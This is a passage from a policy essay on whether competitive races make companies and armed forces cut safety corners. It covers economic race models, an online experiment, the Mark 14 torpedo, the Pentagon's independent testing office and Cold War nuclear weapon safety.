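In all these models, the hidden information is how capable someone is. Firms may also not know whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. As they advance, the risk grows of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops may see its rival pull ahead for a long time,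 and both firms may instead race until disaster strikes.

The numbers in the paper's running example are less alarming than its title. The example assumes a 10 percent discount rate and, if that rate is annual, a technology that causes disaster after about a year of racing on average. Firms that trust each other to be rational can then race endlessly only if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to be noticed. Distrust can lead to disaster with a much shorter delay. If each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic who will never stop, and news of a stop takes two years on average, racing to disaster is the only outcome when each puts the chance of a rational rival below about 9 percent. Above that level, they could also both stop at once. Faster news isn't always better, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

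In the later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can resume work after a pause. Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model too. If a firm's internal capabilities are hidden until deployment, it can speed up and build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

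### Competitors who fall behind

None of this settles whether the leader or the laggard is more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states learn about the technology as the race goes on. In each period a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version it already understands, or use the most powerful version it can build. A laggard with little chance of winning gives up and waits. A laggard that is closer to the leader and badly wants to stop it from winning gambles on the most powerful version, despite the risk. In that situation, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

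A closer race is therefore not always more reckless, which matters for the comparison with companies. Rivalry can intensify because enmity between the two sides grows or because the gap between them shrinks. Stafford and colleagues found that a smaller gap can lower the risk, but more enmity never does.

They also found that safety research can increase the overall risk. If a powerful weapon is made safer, a state may use it when it would otherwise have settled for a weaker one. For the same reason, a military that gets better at testing AI might give it more dangerous jobs.

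### Where military rivalry would sit

Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for real companies or armed forces, so any placement is a judgment.

Enmity is plausibly higher between military rivals than between companies, at least for a weapon that could decide a war. A company that loses a market can copy the winner, find another product or sell itself. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that a firm may prefer a competitor's win to a disaster that would damage the wider economy. In their model, firms can also cut effective enmity by more than a third if they commit by contract to give half of any enormous profits to causes they moderately like. Two hostile states seem unlikely to agree to share a victory in that way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats security as a state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so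 any state that pauses alone loses. That conclusion follows almost directly from the paper's assumption about what states want.

Most military purchases have lower stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second does little harm. If η is 0.2 for such a weapon, the formula gives full safety even at m = 10. So military enmity may be higher than commercial enmity for a system that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and lower for a drone that recognizes trucks slightly better than its predecessor. Racing isn't inevitable even when the stakes are high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and looks for the costs at which pausing is in a state's own interest. It draws on earlier work that calls the race a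 trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would.

Decisiveness is probably lower for most weapons than for commercial products. A slightly better model can win customers this month, but a slightly better missile needs years of production and training before it affects a war, and many other things help decide who wins. The exceptions are weapons that might win a conflict in its first hours, such as some cyberweapons. Commercial decisiveness may not be very high either, given that OpenAI delayed Astra for weeks and still had more subscribers than it could serve. In both cases, behavior depends on how decisive people *believe* the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk, and a defense ministry that hears every week that AI will decide the next war may act as if m were 10.

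Only a few states can compete at the top in military AI, while more companies are building frontier models. In most versions of the race models, fewer competitors means less danger. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because contractors also race one another to win each state's contracts.

Armed forces keep more secrets from each other than companies do, and this secrecy could make a race more or less dangerous. If military races are mostly indecisive, secrecy makes them more dangerous, by the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues. In a highly decisive race, hiding capabilities may reduce the danger. But secrecy about whether the other side has really stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh study, makes restraint harder in most cases.

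The models fit military AI least well in assuming that a disaster ruins everyone, including the side that did not cause it. Most weapon faults do less damage and mainly harm the users or people nearby. If a disaster hurt only the state that caused it, and its rival did no worse than after an ordinary defeat, the calculation for equal rivals would give a safety level of 2/m + 1 − η, again up to a maximum of 1. With m = 10 and η = 0.5, safety would be 0.7 instead of 0.4, because a state has less need to win if a reckless rival can only hurt itself. Faults that harm foreign civilians lower safety, because they barely affect the buyer's payoff.

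In another version of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let some states care less about disasters than others. They found that this makes the race more dangerous, partly because a careful state lowers its own safety when it faces a careless one. If Scharre is right that armed forces accept accidents as normal, military safety would be lower than the basic formula predicts.

### An experiment with paid players

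The models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually play. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main regressions use data from 338.

Each player ran an imaginary company against one competitor. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the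 prize.

Choosing Unsafe put only the player's own earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 percent risk.

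Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their play, but it did not. They added the group with a 10 percent maximum risk after seeing that players behaved differently from their original model. That group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups was significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions.

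Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent, which was often reckless. Over nine rounds, the average length they should have expected, two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 7 points each, while two who always chose Safe would each get 59. But a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe, and it carried only a 10 percent risk. The overall rate of Unsafe choices therefore doesn't show how carelessly people behaved, because some of those choices were good strategy.

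In analyses that the researchers had not planned, players tended to copy their opponents. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The pattern held across the main regressions, but the estimate was much smaller and fell just short of statistical significance in a model that allowed each pair its own overall tendency to choose Unsafe. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

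The finding in the title has weaker support. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both sides had just played Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, the estimate had the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

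Even a firm result would be weak evidence about companies or defense ministries. The players were individuals deciding alone within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. A lab or a program office has budgets, lawyers, testers who can object, and managers who will not personally suffer for a failure. The players also saw exactly what their opponent did in the previous round. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the race models hurt both sides.

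A more basic limit is that the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less careful, because no group worked alone or against a weaker competitor. The three groups differed only in how much risk they faced. Copying is still worth looking for in real institutions. OpenAI has a limited, written form of it in a rule that lets it relax some requirements after a rival releases a dangerous system. An armed force may even skip tests because it wrongly believes its rival has done so.

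## The Mark 14 torpedo, the Sergeant York gun and independent testing

An armed force can test weapons badly even when no competitor is hurrying it. The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, designed in the 1930s, was the main weapon of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. It had three serious faults, and the Navy needed almost two years of combat to find and fix them. No commercial rival had pressed its makers to cut corners, because the Navy's own torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, had held a monopoly on developing and producing torpedoes since 1923.

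### Three faults, each hiding the next

The first fault was that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet deeper than its crew had set it, so it often passed under the target. A history from the Naval Submarine League gives two causes. Newport had calibrated the torpedo with practice heads that were lighter than the real warhead. The torpedo also measured its depth by water pressure, and its sensor sat where water rushing past the hull lowered the pressure, so the controls steered it down until the reading matched the setting. Newport's test recorder also measured pressure, at a spot with almost the same error, so it showed the torpedo running at the right depth. Lowering the recorder into still water would not have exposed the problem, because the error appeared only at speed.

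The second fault was in a secret magnetic exploder, the Mark 6, which was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel. It detected the disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, but that disturbance varies with latitude. A device that worked in the waters off Newport, where the field dips steeply, could go off early or not at all nearer the equator, where the field is almost level. The British and German navies had the same trouble with their magnetic exploders and soon stopped using them.

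The third fault was in the contact exploder, which was supposed to fire when the torpedo struck a hull. It had worked in a torpedo that ran at about 33 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46, and the forces on impact were nearly twice as great. A square hit could bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism and keep the warhead from exploding. Glancing hits set off the warhead more often, so well-aimed torpedoes were more likely to fail.

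Firing live torpedoes at a real hull in the right waters would probably have revealed all three faults, but the Navy could barely afford such tests. Its whole budget averaged less than $350 million a year from 1923 to 1934, and one torpedo cost around $10,000, about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an official Navy history, reports that the Navy never tested production torpedoes against an actual target before the war. Testers filled the head with water instead of explosive, so the torpedo would float up for reuse, and set it to pass beneath the target ship, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. A torpedo that ran too deep would pass that test. The Navy did test the magnetic exploder during its development with two live shots at an old submarine, one of which sank it, according to the Naval Submarine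 League's *A New Perspective*. That mixed result might have been a reason to run more live tests.

Secrecy made matters worse. The Navy guarded the Mark 6 so closely that some of the crews who would use it did not fully know how it worked, and Newport had little contact with outside engineers who might have questioned its work. Secret work did not have to be this isolated. In 1937, Navy researchers shared everything they had on radar with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the bureau that oversaw Newport brought in three companies to help with secret gunnery equipment.

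Japan's torpedo program is a useful comparison because Japanese planners expected to fight a larger American fleet and wanted a weapon that would offset that disadvantage. Cox describes extensive live firing against target ships, which made Japanese torpedoes reliable. But Japan also accepted a danger that the American and British navies had backed away from by burning the Type 93 torpedo's fuel in compressed oxygen. This gave the torpedo great range but caused several accidental explosions during development. At Midway in 1942, the cruiser *Mikuma* suffered fatal damage when her own Type 93s exploded. Fear of a stronger rival seems to have made Japan test more thoroughly whether the weapon would work and worry less about whether it would kill its own sailors. One program cannot establish a pattern, but a buyer would behave this way if competition affected the two kinds of fault differently.

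### How the crews proved it

Tests at Newport in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. On December 24 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes and hit nothing. Her captain ordered the magnetic exploders on his torpedoes switched off, and got into considerable trouble for it. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the captains for the misses, arguing that the weapon had worked in peacetime tests. Several captains lost their commands.

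By the end of April 1942 the bureau had acknowledged the four-foot depth error. In June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had a crew fire at fishing nets off Albany, in Western Australia. A torpedo set to run at 10 feet tore through the net at 25 feet. Lockwood's officers estimated that the torpedoes typically ran about 11 feet too deep. The bureau criticized their methods. It accepted a figure of 10 feet only in August, after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. By then, American submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes.

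Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, many more of them exploded early or failed to explode. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range, and seven blew up before they reached the target. In June, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to switch off the magnetic exploders. The torpedoes then relied on their contact exploders, and more of them were duds. Lockwood, now in Hawaii, had crews fire torpedoes at a cliff. Some did not go off, and when his men took one apart they found the bent pins. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, lighter parts fixed the problem by September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

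Each of the Mark 14's faults hid the next, and the bureau acted promptly on the last one. The Naval Submarine League's history thus partly corrects the story submariners have tended to tell, of brave crews against obstinate bureaucrats. The German navy had a different budget and organization but went to war with nearly the same three faults, so American thrift cannot be the whole explanation. Both navies had let a weapon's designers decide how to test it, and in both the designers at first rejected complaints from the fleet.

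Cox also lists a fourth fault. In rare cases, a Mark 14 could run in a circle and come back at the submarine that had fired it. No American submarine is known to have been lost to a circling Mark 14, although a newer model, the Mark 18, sank the submarine *Tang* that way in 1944. The Navy eventually fixed the faults that let enemy ships escape but never completely solved this one, which may have been a harder engineering problem.

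### Testers outside the program

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a run of embarrassments that included the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and M16 rifles that had jammed in combat, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that campaigns for independent testing.)

A second law followed a dispute over the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry. James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defense secretary's office, wanted testers to fire Soviet-type anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Army preferred to start with component tests and computer models. By Burton's account, its testers filled the fuel tanks with water, which cannot burn. Congress required live-fire testing in the defense law for fiscal 1987, and the Army later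 added armor to the Bradley, along with liners to catch flying fragments.

Both laws restrict when a weapon can move beyond low-rate production, a small run that supplies realistic items for testing and gets the factory started. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major program cannot go beyond that stage until its initial operational testing "is completed." The DOT&E director must approve the test plan beforehand and report to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The live-fire law, in the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs*, sets a similar condition. Its tests must use realistic munitions and consider the crew as well as the vehicle, ship or aircraft, and testers must check that new munitions do enough damage to their targets.

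These laws leave officials a good deal of discretion. A program must complete its operational tests but does not have to pass them. The director can refuse a test plan and tell Congress that a weapon is inadequate, but cannot stop the secretary of defense from buying it. The secretary can also waive full live-fire tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the president can suspend the live-fire law in wartime. DOT&E oversees programs below the cost thresholds only if officials choose to include them, and missile defense had its own, looser rules for years.

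The live-fire law mainly addresses casualties among a system's own users. DOT&E's reports on suitability cover some safety problems, but neither law requires testing how often a weapon would hit the wrong people.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was supposed to protect American tanks from Soviet planes and helicopters. To save time and money, the Army had the gun built from existing parts. Ford Aerospace mounted two 40-millimeter guns on an old tank chassis and aimed them with a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. The Army ordered production in 1982, before anyone had tested a production model under realistic operational conditions.

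The Sergeant York's radar was designed to look for aircraft in open sky and had trouble picking out a helicopter hovering near trees. By the time of the operational tests in 1985, newer Soviet helicopters could also fire missiles from beyond the gun's range, a threat its designers had not planned for. DOT&E's first director, who had started that spring, concluded that the gun did not adequately protect friendly forces in simulated combat and broke down too often, though he found it better than the Vulcan, the gun it was meant to replace. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. He said the improvement over existing weapons did not justify spending more.

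This is the strongest case for institutional caution in the early history of the office. The secretary had plenty of reasons to buy an imperfect gun quickly, since the Cold War was tense, the defense budget was growing fast, the Army wanted the gun, and the supplier had a factory running. But the Soviet threat worked against the program by raising the standard that the gun had to meet, which shows that rivalry does not always lead armed forces to relax their standards. A chatbot company has no real equivalent of this pressure, because its rivals can make its product look worse but do not physically threaten its customers.

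The Sergeant York case doesn't show what Weinberger would have done with a gun that reliably shot down helicopters but occasionally fired on the wrong target, because the tests found that this gun could not do its job. The caution also came late, since the Army had ordered the gun three years before those tests. The decision was Weinberger's, and a secretary more committed to the program could have read the same report and continued it.

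### What an adverse finding can do

It is harder to establish how often DOT&E's criticism has stopped or delayed a program than how often the office has criticized one. Its report for fiscal 2025 counts its verdicts over the previous nine years. DOT&E found 89 of 167 systems operationally effective (53 percent), 77 of 159 suitable, which includes reliability, training and safety, and 40 of 132 survivable. The rest got negative or mixed verdicts. The office doesn't count how many of those programs the Pentagon then canceled, held back or repaired.

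Independent testers judged that almost half the weapons were not fully effective. Cancellations as dramatic as the Sergeant York's are rare, so most bad reports probably lead to something milder, such as repairs, a later retest, or fielding with known faults. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a program fixed its problems, so these percentages show that testers are willing to report bad results, but not that the department acts on them.

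The F-35 fighter shows how a legal barrier to full-rate production can be enforced yet have little effect on how many aircraft are built. Its operational tests ran years late, largely because testers were waiting for a simulator, and the Pentagon could not approve full-rate production until March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft to the United States and its allies, all classed as low-rate production.

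DOT&E has more direct control over test plans. In fiscal 2025 it approved 115 test strategies and plans and rejected two, both because the program had not set aside enough resources to check that its simulations were accurate. It often attached conditions to its approvals, such as testing every intended capability or adding tests in arctic and tropical climates. The low number of rejections might mean that the office is lenient or, equally, that program offices write better plans because they know it can reject them. Nobody has published a comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

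Program offices can also avoid a bad verdict by fielding a system before DOT&E has enough evidence to judge it. Of the 28 system evaluations that DOT&E published in fiscal 2025, 10 lacked the data for a full judgment of effectiveness, suitability or survivability. DOT&E attributed these gaps to early fielding and early operational testing. It judged 16 of the 26 sets of tests it reviewed to be fully adequate, a share similar to earlier years. Among the systems it could judge, it found 4 of 11 effective and 3 of 13 suitable. Those rates are lower than before, but the numbers are too small to establish a decline.

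### The order of May 2025

Hegseth gave his reasons for cutting the office in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a two-page memo dated May 27. He wrote that an internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and that these hampered the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The office would be left with 30 civilians, only one of whom could be a senior executive, and 15 military personnel. He ended its contractor support within seven days and put its senior leaders on leave. He did not mention China or any other rival in the memo.

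Counts of the previous staff vary. Military Times gave the highest, 126 authorized civilian positions. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 89, and a defense official counted 82 civilians actually at work, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order removed well over half of the civilian staff by any of these counts. The office had regained some positions by January 2026. The cyber team had nine of its original ten positions, but the land warfare team had only five of 19.

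The office also shortened its list of programs, but proportionally less than it cut its staff. By GAO's figures, there were about three programs per civilian position before the order and almost four afterward. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programs or for unfamiliar types of weapon, and Military Times reports gaps in electronic warfare. The end of one support contract interrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor more of the programs on the faster middle-tier route.

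POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that DOT&E reduced the number of programs whose operational testing it oversees from 251 to 152, and that the Army's new rifle was one of those removed. This was an odd choice, since failures of the M16 had helped bring about DOT&E's creation. The Army can still test the rifle itself, and DOT&E's 2025 report has an entry on it. But soldiers now depend more on the Army, which chose the rifle, to find its faults, much as submarine crews once depended on Newport.

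DOT&E has not blamed the staff cuts for the ten incomplete evaluations, and the cuts may not have caused them, since most of that testing and fielding must have been planned before the order. But the 2025 report came out under the acting director Hegseth appointed in the memo, and he used its introduction to endorse the department's push for speed. Congress wanted a separate account of how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, but it had still not arrived in May.

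Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will cost far more than the $300 million a year that Hegseth promised to save. This is only a forecast, but it is plausible because a single program on the scale of the Sergeant York would use up six years of savings, even without adjusting for inflation.

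### Does testing cause the delays?

The reformers complain that American weapons take too long to arrive, and few people dispute this. The House Armed Services Committee called the acquisition system "broken and too slow, rigid and bureaucratic," according to AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Text Outlines Acquisition Reform*. The contractor, the program office and the operational testers run separate rounds of testing that can duplicate one another. A year-long test makes little sense for a drone whose software changes every month, because by the end the testers are judging a version that nobody uses. DOT&E accepts part of this case and wants to combine the rounds and collect realistic data earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix.

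Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, find little evidence that test requirements cause long delays, and report that former acquisition leaders trace many delays to too little testing. Their example is the augmented-reality headsets that the Army ordered from Microsoft in 2018, in an agreement worth up to $22 billion. Four years later, auditors found that officials had not defined how widely soldiers had to accept the headsets for the program to count as a success. After seven years and $1.5 billion, the Army still had no prototype that worked well enough. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also finds the department slow, but its subtitle calls for requiring mature technologies.

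Toh and Gledhill work for organizations that favor more oversight, and a single example, whether a troubled headset or a drone, does not settle the matter. It would be more useful to know how many months programs spend waiting for tests, counted separately from the months they spend repairing the faults that tests find. Testing is responsible only for the wait, because the faults would exist without it, and a program that skips the test may have to deal with them later in combat, as the Navy did with the Mark 14. Neither side has produced these figures. The reformers have the heavier burden of proof because they are asking to remove a check that has found serious problems in about half the weapons it examined.

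Congress has adopted part of what the reformers wanted. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, created an alternative testing pathway. An earlier Senate draft would have relied heavily on companies to run their own tests, and Toh and Gledhill warned that this approach would blur the line between developmental and operational testing. The final version lets some software and other fast-moving programs apply for different treatment but doesn't guarantee it, according to War on the Rocks, an online defense journal. The department has gone further on its own authority by setting up a Barrier Removal Board in 2026 that can waive internal rules for AI projects.

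The same act protects some testing by preventing the department from eliminating certain "red teams," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These groups support operational tests and attack the department's own systems to find weaknesses. For fiscal 2027, a Senate bill would tie part of the alternative pathway to software programs and drop a reference to hardware. In the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a committee proposed that DOT&E again have enough deputy directors to supervise its work, all of them senior executives. That would reverse Hegseth's limit of one but would not by itself restore the staff they would supervise.

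## Nuclear weapons and submarines in the Cold War

The United States built most of its nuclear weapons while racing the Soviet Union, and a fault in one of them could have destroyed an American city. These weapons are the clearest historical test of how a military race affects safety behavior. Engineers set very strict safety standards and found good ways to meet them, but the armed forces kept some weapons on alert for years after the engineers had warned that they fell short. During the same race, the Navy began to make its submarines safer within months of a disaster.

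Much of this section's account of nuclear weapons comes from William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety for three decades, mostly at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Stevens took part in many of these disputes, and his history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), names the colleagues who helped the safety work and the officials who obstructed it. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtained the history through a freedom of information request, points out that a complete account would also need the military's side.

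### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. These aims conflict because each switch that prevents an accidental explosion is another part that could fail when a crew needs the bomb. A commander who fears a surprise attack also wants bombs already loaded on aircraft, which exposes them to crashes and fires. According to the National Security Archive (2014), a 1986 Sandia study found that the United States could not claim, in absolute terms, to be doing everything possible to keep combat-ready weapons safe.

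Crews stored the nuclear material for early bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it before use. In the late 1950s the United States moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which hold the nuclear core permanently inside a shell of conventional explosive. These were quicker to use, but safety now depended on the weapon's design rather than on keeping the core separate.

One danger was that a crash might set off the explosive. In an intended detonation, the explosive compresses the core evenly. A bullet or a fire would probably set it off at a single point and compress the core unevenly. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation that starts at a single point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Before 1968, Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts, had interpreted this more loosely. Stevens explains that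 it accepted a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear yield from a particular weak spot, because the chance that an accident would set off the explosive at that spot was itself about one in 1,000. Under the new definition, a weapon had to meet the one-in-a-million limit even if an accident was unlikely to set off the explosive at its weak spot.

The other danger was a false firing signal. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, limited the chance that a warhead's own components would cause it to detonate before launch. The limit was one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and one in a million for each accident or similar exposure. The old limit had been one in a million, but it was unclear whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, it would have allowed about a one-in-100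 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in a stockpile of 10,000, compared with one in 100,000 under the one-in-a-billion limit.

Walske wrote that he expected the new standards to add nothing to development times or costs. The standards applied to future weapons, however, and thousands of older ones remained in service.

### Three crashes

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The breakup pulled out the pins that kept one bomb from arming. That bomb's parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through its normal sequence until a switch still set to "safe" stopped it. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so it got less far through the sequence. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote that one simple low-voltage switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe." He concluded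 that this model of bomb was not safe enough for B-52s on airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

The switch worked, but the crash had defeated several other safeguards at once, and switches can fail too. In 1962 an Air Force crew unloaded four bombs at an overseas base and found their safety switches set to armed. Stevens recounts a seven-month investigation that traced the fault to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring. The Pentagon did not classify the event as an accident.

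In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in its bombs also went off, contaminating the ice with plutonium. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. The one-point safety standard is meant to prevent such explosions but did not address scattered plutonium, and a handful of accidents cannot confirm that it meets its odds of one in a million.

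The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, cut back its airborne alert flights after Palomares and ended them after Thule. The command gave up little by doing so, which weakens the case that it learned quickly from the accidents in the middle of an arms race. It still had other bombers loaded on runways, and Stevens reports that the flights had become expensive and that missiles had taken over the most urgent targets.

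In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan drew a more troubling lesson from Thule, arguing that large organizations cannot foresee all the dangerous interactions within their systems and that extra safeguards can create new ones. The bomber had been watching an early-warning radar station so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the station from a communications failure. If the plane's bombs had detonated and destroyed the station, the result would have looked like a Soviet attack.

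Eric Schlosser shares much of this pessimism in *Command and Control* (2013), but he gives more weight to engineers who proposed specific fixes that officials rejected. If Sagan is right, even a military with no rival would have had some of these close calls. Schlosser's account suggests that officials could have prevented many of them by adopting the fixes. Sagan's argument fits the Thule flights better, while Schlosser's is a better fit for the history of the older bombs.

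### Keeping a firing signal out

Sandia set up a small weapon safety department under Stevens in 1968. Its researchers heated circuit boards and found that the plastic insulation could conduct electricity once charred. In a burning bomb, current could therefore take paths that weren't on any wiring diagram, so engineers couldn't reliably calculate the odds that it would reach the detonators.

By mid-1969 the group had a design that made this calculation unnecessary. It puts the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that blocks stray electricity. Power can enter only through a "strong link," a switch that closes when it receives a particular pattern of signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The weapon also contains "weak links," parts that it cannot detonate without and that fail early under stress. For example, a capacitor might stop working at a temperature that the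 strong link can survive. In a fire, the capacitor fails first, so the bomb can no longer detonate by the time the barrier gives way.

This design eases the conflict between "always" and "never" because the bomb still works when the crew sends the right pattern. But adding it to an older bomb meant paying for the work and taking the bomb out of service.

### Who resisted the refits

In early 1974, Bob Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, proposed refitting the older bombs on alert. The first opposition came from within Sandia, where, according to Stevens, two vice presidents argued that a refit would suggest the laboratory had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

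Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, took the matter to the government that November. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon and replacing four others with newer models. Until that was done, he wanted these weapons kept off quick-reaction alert except for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons."

Stevens describes the response as mostly delay disguised as detailed safety studies. Sandia showed its burned circuit boards to Donald Cotter, who had managed weapons work at Sandia before he became the Pentagon's top nuclear weapons official. Cotter and Ernest Graves, the general in charge of the civilian side of the program, reacted angrily. The National Security Archive says they took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

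The objections to repairing the bombs in Stevens's account of this dispute are about pride, money and replacements that were supposedly on the way. Nobody in it argues that repairs would give the Soviet Union an advantage. Rivalry had put the bombs on alert, but more ordinary motives helped keep them there unrepaired. Readiness probably mattered as well. A Defense Department safety manual called for improvements only as far as they were "consistent with cost and operational feasibility," so an official could put off a refit without arguing that the risk was small.

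The dispute lasted longest over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on runway alert. By 1989 Sandia had been concerned about the missile's warhead for some 15 years. Peurifoy invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing in February 1988 and received no reply. A review for the Energy Department that year, led by the contractor Gordon Moe, found that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident was "unacceptably high." Sandia's president then wrote to a fairly junior official, softening the language to protect the relationship, and also received no reply.

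The government acted only after people outside the weapons program became involved. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989, heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new energy secretary had heard it. In spring 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress about their concerns, and in May the *Washington Post* published the story. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert bombers in June and made the ban permanent in December, after a joint study confirmed that the missile's safety was inadequate.

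Stevens calls it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors and instead credits persistence, luck and a leak to the press. His dates also fit another explanation, weaker rivalry with the Soviet Union. By June 1990 the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Soviet threat was receding, so the ban was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1974. Because the publicity came at the same time, its effect cannot be separated from that of weaker rivalry in the SRAM-A case.

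### What the Drell panel found

That summer the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. They reported in December 1990 that only slightly more than half of American nuclear weapons had the modern electrical safety system, more than 20 years after Sandia had conceived it. About a quarter had "insensitive" explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire. Better computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than designers had believed.

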